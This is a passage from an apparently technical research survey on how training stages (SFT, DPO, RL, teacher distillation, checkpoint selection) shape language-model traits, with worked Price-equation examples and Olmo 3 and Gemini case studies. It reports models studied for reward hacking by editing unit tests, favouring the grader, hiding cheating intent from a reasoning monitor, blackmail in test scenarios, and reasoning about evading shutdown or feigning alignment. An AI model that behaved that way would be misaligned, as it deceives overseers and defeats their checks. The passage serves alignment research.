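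Suppose users suggest an answer to each question and the reward depends only on whether the model's answer is correct. One update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Share before | Factor $\omega$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, disagrees | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
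| Wrong, disagrees | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

Agreement rises from 50% to 52%, and the covariance is $0.52 - 1 \times 0.50 = 0.02$. The reward has no term for agreement, but agreement rose because it was more common among correct answers. *Trait Hitchhiking* calls such a trait a hitchhiker. If further updates also depended only on correctness, agreement would level off at 60%, its share among the correct answers.

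In this example $\omega$ depends only on the reward, so the selection term is proportional to the covariance between trait and reward that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used for their forecasts. This is not true in general. Methods A and B earned equal rewards, so a forecast from rewards alone would have shown no change in their proportions, but A's probability grew by a larger factor. The covariance with $\omega$ includes this difference in growth.

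The researchers tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. Across training runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right. They then showed each model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions to see whether its answer changed with the suggestion.

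When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the final models followed almost every wrong suggestion. When only 10% or 25% were right, or when training included no suggestions, suggestions had almost no effect on the final models. Averaged over three runs per condition, the sum of the selection terms came within 0.033 of the measured change.

Here, though, following the suggestion itself helped earn the reward. With four options, a suggestion that is right half of the time is twice as accurate as guessing, and following it may have been the easiest way for a model this weak at arithmetic to earn the reward. This also explains how the trait could approach 100% instead of levelling off as in the small example. The finding still matters for a reviewer, because "reward correct answers" describes the reward completely and accurately, but the reviewer would also need to see the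 prompts to understand why it produced a highly suggestible model.

A second experiment followed internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on grade-school maths. Before training, the researchers picked five features that were associated with high reward, five that were associated with low reward and five that were unrelated to it. The high-reward features generally rose, the low-reward features generally fell, and the unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

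The Price equation is true by definition, so the close match shows only that a reviewer can estimate its terms from a manageable number of samples. It doesn't show that anyone can predict the course of training, since computing $\omega$ requires the checkpoints from both before and after the update. This is why the researchers call the equation an accounting mechanism. They also kept the transmission term at zero by freezing the layers where they measured the features, which an ordinary training run would not do. A feature's correlation with reward at the start is more useful for forecasting, because it usually predicted the direction in which the feature changed.

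### Varied training and general strategies

The Price equation measures how much selection a trait received, but not which part of training was responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework describes in measurable quantities the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It is meant to help developers find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and change that pressure, instead of training against the trait itself.

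The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure, since it favours reward-seeking in the toy model of *Physics of RL*.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a run makes $N$ updates, spread evenly over $E$ environments. A narrow habit helps in one environment and gets reinforcement from $N/E$ updates. A general strategy helps everywhere and gets reinforcement from all $N$. In the toy model, each push is also proportional to the starting probability, $p_{\text{narrow}}$ or $p_{\text{general}}$. If the advantages are equal, the general strategy gets the larger total push when

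$$E > \frac{p_{\text{narrow}}}{p_{\text{general}}}$$

If narrow habits start at 10% and the general strategy at 0.5%, the threshold is 20 environments. With fewer, the model mostly learns a collection of habits, and with more, the general strategy has the advantage.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a boundary of this kind. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant however rare it was at the start, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A comment on the paper points out that this mainly depends on reinforcement in one environment carrying over to the others. If it doesn't, the model has to learn the general strategy separately in each environment, like any other habit. The comment adds that explicit reasoning about reward might also spread because it improves quickly, even if it works badly at first.

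Developers usually respond to a narrow bad habit in a model by adding more kinds of tasks. According to Højmark and colleagues, this may fail against reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker scores as well as an aligned model on the new tasks too. A run with 10 environments and a run with 1,000 might have the same list of rewards, so a reviewer should also ask how many distinct environments the run used.

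### Siding with the grader

The best evidence from a large model comes from the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied. Whether the late checkpoint would break a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, this belief again changed the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early one's.

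Most of their measurements used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. These have no right answer, so a preference for one option shows whose taste the model follows. The researchers first fine-tuned models on documents about one party's taste, but this failed because the models generalized that taste to everyone else. They therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite tastes and trained two copies of each model, swapping the tastes in the second copy. The difference between the copies shows which party has more influence.

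They did this at four checkpoints of the run, comparing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The grader's influence grew relative to all three from the early to the late checkpoints. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to preferences in general. The increase was smaller and inconsistent on two of the four main tests, one with ethical dilemmas and one with realistic agentic coding.

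The method also showed a larger gap for two models that were known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheats. The documents about graders mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few exploits.

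No reward in such a run has a term for pleasing the grader. In terms of the Price equation, attention to the grader was probably more common among the answers that training reinforced. However, the evidence that this attention grew over training comes from short tasks and a single run of one model family. The researchers needed many attempts to make the synthetic documents work, so a negative result for another model could just mean that the documents had failed. As a check, they also trained a model to favour users, but on three of four tests the method wrongly placed the grader slightly ahead.

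Reading the model's reasoning would have been simpler but less complete. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model had written nothing about grading.

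### Penalties that hide what they were meant to remove

The obvious response to an unwanted trait is to subtract it from the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* suggests

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{task}}(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ scores the trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This works only if $s$ measures the trait itself. If it measures whether the model mentions the trait, training selects against the mentions.

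Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested this deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model during reinforcement learning when a monitor found an intent to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intent and still cheated. A reviewer reading only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend against strong optimization pressure on a model's written reasoning.

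The toy model's update rule reproduces the pattern. Suppose honest work earns 0.8, any shortcut earns 1, and discussing the shortcut loses 0.5. The last two columns give the push on each option, $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$.

| Option | Share | Push without the penalty | Push with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Shortcut, discussed | 40% | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10% | +0.01 | +0.03 |

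The penalty helps honest work at first. But it also makes training reinforce unmentioned shortcuts three times as strongly. Their reward hasn't changed, but the penalty lowers the average reward that training compares it to. The shortcuts now receive a higher reward than anything else the model does, so with enough training they become its dominant behavior.

Developers could also penalize the written reasoning by accident, if they pass the whole rollout to a grader that should see only the code. This penalty would be part of that stage's objective, because the optimizer acts on it, but a design document written before the run would not include it. To find such a penalty, a reviewer has to check which parts of a rollout each grader received.

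Even a penalty on the cheating itself can have this effect if the monitor that triggers it misses some cases. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative. When a monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that rollout to a set of extra parameters instead of lowering the reward. The developers delete these parameters after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

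## Tracing a behaviour to the stage that produced it

A reviewer who has the checkpoints saved between stages can measure a behaviour after each stage to see when it changed. If the reviewer can also retrain the model, they can repeat the sequence with one stage left out or its data replaced, then compare the final models. This comparison tests a different causal claim, that the final model's behaviour depends on that stage or its data.

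Only one stage lies between two neighbouring checkpoints, so a difference between them shows that this stage, starting from that model, changed the behaviour. It doesn't show how the final model would behave if the stage were left out. Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline requests before SFT, 40% after it and 50% after reinforcement learning. Without SFT, reinforcement learning might still have raised the rate to 50%. Or it might never have sampled a refusal on the requests the base model didn't already refuse, and the rate would have stayed at 10%. The three measurements are consistent with both possibilities, so distinguishing them requires rerunning reinforcement learning without SFT.

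Leaving out a stage removes its data, loss and training steps at once. Replacing only the data shows more specifically what the data contributed. Either kind of rerun needs several random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can produce different models.

Comparisons of public checkpoints support only the weaker kind of claim. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a study of how models track information in a prompt, describes its checkpoint comparisons as observational and notes that they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

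### When models acquire their stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) combined repeated measurement with data swaps to find out when a model acquires its stance on contested topics. They used four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, or on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps on WildChat and every 100 on Alpaca, and later applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models.

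Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives $v_t(T)_s$, the probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$.

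*Drift magnitude* is the change in that probability from the start of a stage, $t$, to its end, $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. For example, if support for a topic rises from 0.30 to a final peak of 0.60, and enters the interval around that peak after 200 of 2,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.10.

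SFT changed stances a lot and early. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The base model and the loss were the same, so the difference comes from the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built to teach general instruction-following, and WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers.

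Part of the measured jump may be an artefact, since a base model doesn't reliably answer questions. Bhatia and colleagues had to add "Response:" to the prompts to get answers from theirs.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

For the next stage, Bhatia and colleagues used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms. PPO is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model, here with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. SimPO trains directly on the pairs, as DPO does, but drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

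$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the lead that the preferred answer should have. Once it has that lead, the loss has little left to gain.

Preference training mostly left the model's stances as they were after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the chosen and rejected answers in the preference datasets usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers in a pair support immigration, training the model to prefer one does not train it to change its stance.

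To test this, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained one set of models with the supporting answers preferred and another with the opposing answers preferred. The table shows how much the probability of supporting immigration changed.

| Algorithm | Ordinary pairs (UltraFeedback) | Opposed pairs, support preferred |
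|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO clearly fits the explanation. On this topic at least, PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with opposed pairs than with ordinary ones, though the comparison is rough because the starting models may differ. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that stance, because SFT had made it improbable. Ordinary data could also have a sizeable effect, as when SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.38 from SFT.

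PPO and DPO have the same optimum when $\beta$ and the comparisons match, so the gap between 0.00 and 0.53 is another sign that real training stages don't stop at the optimum. DPO also moved stances further when $\beta$ was larger, which is the opposite of what should happen at the optimum, so these runs had probably not converged.

### The same data in different sequences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that studying a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's effects from what it inherited from earlier stages. They therefore compared five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They trained on survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and varied one group's share of the answers from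 0% to 100%.

All five sequences produced models that leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. The lean was weakest when GRPO came last, and swapping DPO and GRPO changed it even with the same data mixture. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data could remove an existing lean, but DPO on balanced data left most of it. For some starting models, no mixture of data could restore balance once the sequence included GRPO.

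A model's training history also affected how stable its final stance was. Liu and colleagues scaled down the parameter changes from the last stage in models that ended up leaning Democratic. In two-stage models that had leaned Republican after SFT, 59% of the answers that matched the Democratic majority switched to the Republican majority's answer, compared with 1% in those that had leaned Democratic all along. Testing only the final models would not have revealed this difference.

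### Gemini without its later stages

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar comparison on production models. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT mixture, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

The tests included single-prompt alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit, and an automatic rater checked whether it cheated. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymized prompts from free-tier users and rated the answers and the written reasoning for several behaviours.

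The SFT-only and released models scored about the same throughout, which the team had not expected. For these behaviours, the models didn't need the later stages to score roughly as the released models did. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, and the team credits the two together. The team also warns against extending the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

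Similar averages can still hide changes that cancel out, such as a stage that makes a model safer on some prompts and less safe on others. The comparison also doesn't show where the SFT data got their influence, a question the team took up in its next post.

### Swapping the answers

In current pipelines, another model, called the teacher, often writes the answers in the SFT data. Google DeepMind's team studied three of Gemini's peculiarities to find out whether they came from the prompts, the answers or pretraining. The three were expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says the answer is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario.

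The method needs a second pipeline whose final model lacks the behaviours, and the team used Olmo 3's. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's public SFT data and trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on them several times, each time with a different set of answers. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote one set, the original answers in the Olmo data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

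The student still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely stopped both when trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher or lower in line with their teachers, so the result isn't peculiar to Olmo's data. But students doubted the date less than their teachers did, and blackmailed more.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, and then hardly depended on the teacher. Pretraining seems to matter too, because after training on Olmo's data, Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's.

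The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For doubts about the date, it picked the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. It swapped or deleted only those.

| Answers to the suspect prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
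| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Still present |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo's | Still absent |

Deleting the suspect prompts would have barely changed each behaviour, even though the first two rows suggest that those prompts fully explain it. After deletion, the model has no examples of how to handle dates and seems to generalize from the thousands of other answers by the same teacher. Replacement gives it examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The team doesn't know which features of the remaining answers cause the original behaviour.

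Blackmail was also much easier to bring back than doubts about the date. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased the blackmail rate. The team suspects the student picks up a general readiness to role-play. The Olmo comparison is weaker here because the fine-tuned Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its low rate may reflect a lack of ability rather than restraint.

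### Teachers as a source of behaviour

Filtering has also worked poorly on smaller models. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, looked for the SFT examples behind habits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples and retraining barely changed most of these habits, though refusal was an exception. To save compute, they trained only a small set of parameters added to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so the results might differ with full fine-tuning. *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes a simple way to reproduce the Gemini team's findings without access to a company's pipeline.

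These failures may occur because the filter misses mild examples. But *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed from teacher to student through filtered records of agents' actions. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this happened even though the filter kept most of the data.

Traits can even pass between models through unrelated data. In research from Anthropic's fellows programme, a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred owls. The preference transferred only when both had the same base model. The Gemini team takes this as evidence that its own results have another cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro started from different parameters.

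The restriction to a shared base model may not hold for every kind of data. Liu and colleagues had their Llama teachers answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge or maths. They then trained students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers. In every combination, students of the two opposed teachers differed in the expected direction on the opinion questions.

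For a composite objective, this means that rewards can enter through the SFT data. If SFT converges on a teacher's answers, the student's policy on those prompts becomes the teacher's. If the teacher itself went through KL-penalized stages that reached their optimum, then

$$\pi_{\text{student}} \approx \pi_{\text{teacher}} \propto \pi_0^{\text{teacher}} \exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{r_i^{\text{teacher}}}{\beta_i^{\text{teacher}}}\Big)$$

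The rewards on the right were used to train another model, perhaps at another company, so they don't appear in the student's own list of stages. Even if SFT produced a behaviour in the student, reinforcement learning may have produced it earlier in the other model. Olmo 3 is an example, since two reasoning models wrote the original answers in the Gemini team's experiment.

When a developer doesn't name the teacher model, the student's outputs may still reveal it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their own teacher's grammatical patterns more than those of other candidate teachers, even after copied formatting markers are removed.

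### Stage-by-stage measurements on Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from each stage, so outside researchers have measured many behaviours across the same sequence of checkpoints. The Instruct branch, for direct answers, and the Think branch, for answers with written reasoning, start from the same base model. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Safety mostly follows the pattern seen in Gemini. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate one answer per harmful request from each of twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of answers rated unsafe on two sets of requests.

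| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the safety improvement over the base model. DPO then made both branches less safe. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning restored part of the lost safety in the Instruct branch and left the Think branch safer than it was after SFT. The later stages still mattered, since the Instruct branch's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between SFT and the final model.

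Other behaviours also seem to date from SFT. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave models choices between gambles and found that models trained for reasoning came much closer to maximizing the expected payoff than conversational ones. They saw no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, and hypothesize that its reasoning and conversational branches diverged during SFT.

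*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models discount a source that reports statistically impossible figures. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its estimate, Olmo 3 gave valid figures only 0.02 more weight than impossible ones after SFT, and 0.06 more after the last round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on the model's sensitivity to an unsuitable description of the method, where the corresponding difference was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO and 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning.

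Related models show a similar mixture. In OLMo 2, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that the base model failed to recall information in 194 of 400 attempts. The number of failures fell to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 after the two later stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed quirks that Tülu 3 models had learned in SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, with no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not remove them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's explanations of its own answers may become more faithful during post-training.

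Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) disagree most clearly in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Think model and counted how often it expressed reasoning such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or only appearing aligned.

| Checkpoint | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
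| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A reviewer who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints would see the rate fall by 13 points but miss that it had first risen by 21. A developer who stopped reinforcement learning at step 200 would have released a very different model but documented the same reward.

The exact figures are uncertain. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which could affect the results for a model that reasons at length. The rise after DPO could be due to chance. The reasoning appeared on 18 tasks where it had been absent and disappeared from 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the stage had no effect. The later fall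 is better supported, and the rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

### What heavy reinforcement learning may still change

SFT may dominate these results partly because it comes first and determines most of what the tests measure. Olmo 3's developers also released models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Latif and colleagues found that these models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% with training on instruction-following to 55.7% with training on general requests. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so reinforcement learning substantially lowered the rate in some cases and raised it in others. The models differed in training data as well as rewards, so the rewards alone may not explain the range.

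Standard tests can also miss a change in why a model behaves as it does. The o3 run described earlier increased the grader's influence on the model, and Højmark and colleagues could detect this only by changing what the model believed about its grader. The Gemini team's coding task measures how often a model cheats, but two models that cheat equally often could still respond differently to beliefs about their grader. OpenAI's experiment with rewards for beneficial traits is further evidence against treating reinforcement learning as a minor influence.

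*Value Drifts* provides less evidence on this, because its models had at most 8 billion parameters and received no reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The amount of reinforcement learning in a pipeline probably determines how far the findings on SFT apply, but nobody has published a comparison that varies only that amount in a large model.

### Judging another developer's model

When a model's checkpoints are private, a reviewer can reasonably suspect the SFT data first if the behaviour is a refusal habit, a political stance or a stylistic quirk. There is much less reason to do so for behaviour in long agentic tasks or around graders. In either case, the reviewer cannot rule out a stage just because it had little effect on Gemini or Olmo.

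The most useful scores to request are those of the SFT checkpoint and the final model on the same tests. The tests need to be large. If about a quarter of answers show a behaviour, 76 questions per checkpoint leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between the two checkpoints. A 3-point margin takes about 1,600 questions per checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. If the behaviour is already as common after SFT as in the final model, the later stages were not needed to produce it, although a new reward might still remove it.

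The reviewer should also ask which models wrote the SFT answers and how those models were trained. Given the results on Gemini and Olmo, a developer's claim that it filtered every example of some behaviour out of the data is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. The reviewer should ask for a test of the retrained model. If the behaviour is still there, having a different teacher model answer the suspect prompts is a better next step than filtering more strictly.

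## Reconstructing the objective from training records

A reviewer with access to training records can write down most of the composite objective stage by stage and identify the terms that remain unknown. The safest approach is to work backwards from the released checkpoint, finding the run that produced it and the checkpoint that run started from, then repeating this until reaching the randomly initialized network. A pipeline diagram is less reliable because it may leave out merges, restarts, and branches that start from each other's checkpoints.

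### The record for one stage

For each stage, the reviewer fills in eight entries.

| Entry | What to write down | What it changes in the composite objective |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The exact file, and any merge behind it | Which earlier stages can still influence the model |
| Data | Sources, shares, sizes and weights on the loss | The coefficients within the stage |
| Loss or reward | The formula, who or what assigns the score, and what the grader sees | The terms themselves |
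| Reference model and $\beta$ | The frozen checkpoint and the strength of the penalty | Which earlier rewards stay in the sum, and how much this one counts |
| Learning rate and steps | The schedule the run actually followed, and the batch size | The weight of a stage that stopped early |
| Filters | What each filter removed, and at what point | The coefficients of single examples |
| Teachers | The models that wrote the answers, and how their developers trained them | Rewards that come in from another model's training |
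| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | The candidates, the tests and all the scores | A selection pressure that no loss mentions |

A source's effective weight depends on its length, repetition and difficulty as well as its share in the data entry. Filters also change the weights. If a filter keeps document $x$ with probability $a(x)$, training on the filtered corpus has the same expected loss, up to a constant factor, as training on the full corpus with each document's loss multiplied by $a(x)$. Suppose medical pages make up 2% of a corpus, and a filter for harmful text removes 40% of them and 5% of everything else. Medicine's share drops to 1.3%, so a table of pre-filter shares would overstate its coefficient by more than half.

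If a judge model assigns the reward, the entry should include the judge's version and its written criteria, because either can change during a run. The entry should also list which parts of a rollout the judge received, in case the judge scored the written reasoning by accident.

Teachers need an entry even in stages without a reward, because a student can pick up behaviour that another company's rewards produced.

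### Choosing a checkpoint adds a selection pressure

Developers often train several candidates for a stage and pass on the one with the best benchmark scores. The final model therefore depends on the benchmarks, even though they aren't part of any loss or reward. For example, a developer might do four fine-tuning runs that differ only in their learning rate and pass on the model that scores best.

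| Candidate | Benchmark average | Refusals of borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 15% |
| B | 62 | 14% |
| C | 63 | 12% |
| D | 66 | 7% |

The developer keeps D, which refuses 7% of borderline requests. The four candidates refuse 12% on average, so keeping D lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points compared with picking a candidate at random, even though nobody looked at refusals. The Price equation gives the same result if each candidate counts as one individual, with $\omega = 4$ for D and 0 for the others. The covariance is then $7 - 12 = -5$ points.

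If scores and traits are roughly normally distributed among $n$ candidates, the expected change in a trait is

$$\Delta T \approx \rho\, c_n\, \sigma_T$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates, and $\rho$ is its correlation with the benchmark score. The constant $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. If there are four candidates, the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 4 points, the trait moves by about 2 points.

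The effect of one choice is small, but developers choose among candidates at every stage, often with similar benchmarks, so the changes can add up. Selection can also act on traits that the stage's loss barely affects, including differences that come only from the random seed. Some of the benchmark gain is luck. If half the variance between candidates' scores is noise, about half of the winner's lead over the average will disappear on a fresh test.

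When to stop training is also a choice of this kind. The changes that Alparslan and colleagues measured during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning suggest that it can matter a lot.

A reviewer should therefore ask how many candidate checkpoints there were and what the rejected ones scored. If the developer kept the rejected checkpoints, the reviewer can measure refusals or other traits in them directly.

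### The record of Olmo 3's base model

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good model for trying this procedure because its developers released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Base training had three stages, all using the next-token loss.

| Entry | Pretraining | Mid-training | Long-context extension |
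|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | The best pretraining data, with added maths, code, questions, instructions and written reasoning | Long documents and mid-training data |
| Tokens, 7B model | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens, 32B model | 5.5 trillion | Two runs of 100 billion each | 100 billion |
| Checkpoint passed on (32B) | End of the shortened run | Merge of the two runs | Chosen after merges and evaluations |

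The reviewer should take the learning rate from the logs, not the original plan, because the developers departed from the plan in both pretraining runs. For the 7B model, they started with a learning rate curve designed for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. For the 32B model, they stopped a 5.93-trillion-token schedule at 5.5 trillion.

The learning rate is also hard to interpret without the batch size. The 32B model's peak learning rate was 0.0006, twice the 7B model's 0.0003. But the 32B model trained on 8 million tokens per update, compared with 4 million for the 7B model, so it made fewer than half as many updates. The product of peak learning rate and number of updates differs by less than 10% between the two models.

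Filters and data shares overlap in this recipe. Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and repeated documents according to their quality, so $a(x)$ is above 1 for the documents they rated highest. A reviewer who lists only the sources would miss this weighting within each source.

Mid-training used less than 2% of the 7B model's training tokens but raised its average on maths benchmarks from 23.3 to 59.8 and on code from 19.6 to 32.1. The long-context stage then lowered the maths average to 54.6. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused the recipe for a model with a different architecture and published these scores for Olmo 3 after each stage as a comparison.

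The mid-training data included instructions and written reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The "base model" in the composite objective had therefore already been trained on some of what SFT teaches. If other models generated some of that text, the record needs a teacher entry for mid-training as well.

Merrill and colleagues report that the two runs merged for the 32B model used different 100-billion-token subsets of the mid-training data. Averaging the parameters of two runs with the same loss and similar data probably removes noise more than it changes the target. If the runs had different data mixtures, choosing which to merge would act as another mixture weight.

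To choose the base model's data, Ettinger and colleagues built a benchmark suite, OlmoBaseEval, and trained small models of up to a billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They grouped the benchmarks into clusters, mainly by whether they ranked 70 existing models in a similar order, and compared average scores over these clusters. The suite covers maths, code, science, reading and general knowledge. It doesn't test honesty or refusals, so any influence the selection had on those traits was incidental.

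Selecting training data by benchmark score can favour data that resemble the tests over data that teach a general skill. The developers therefore held out four benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release. Compared with OLMo 2, its predecessor, the 32B base model gained 8.0 points on the maths suite and 7.6 on the held-out maths benchmark. For code, the gains were 19.2 and 13.6 points. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that most of the improvement was in general skill.

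### The record of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct

Olmo 3 Think went through three more stages. The training times below are for the 32B model.

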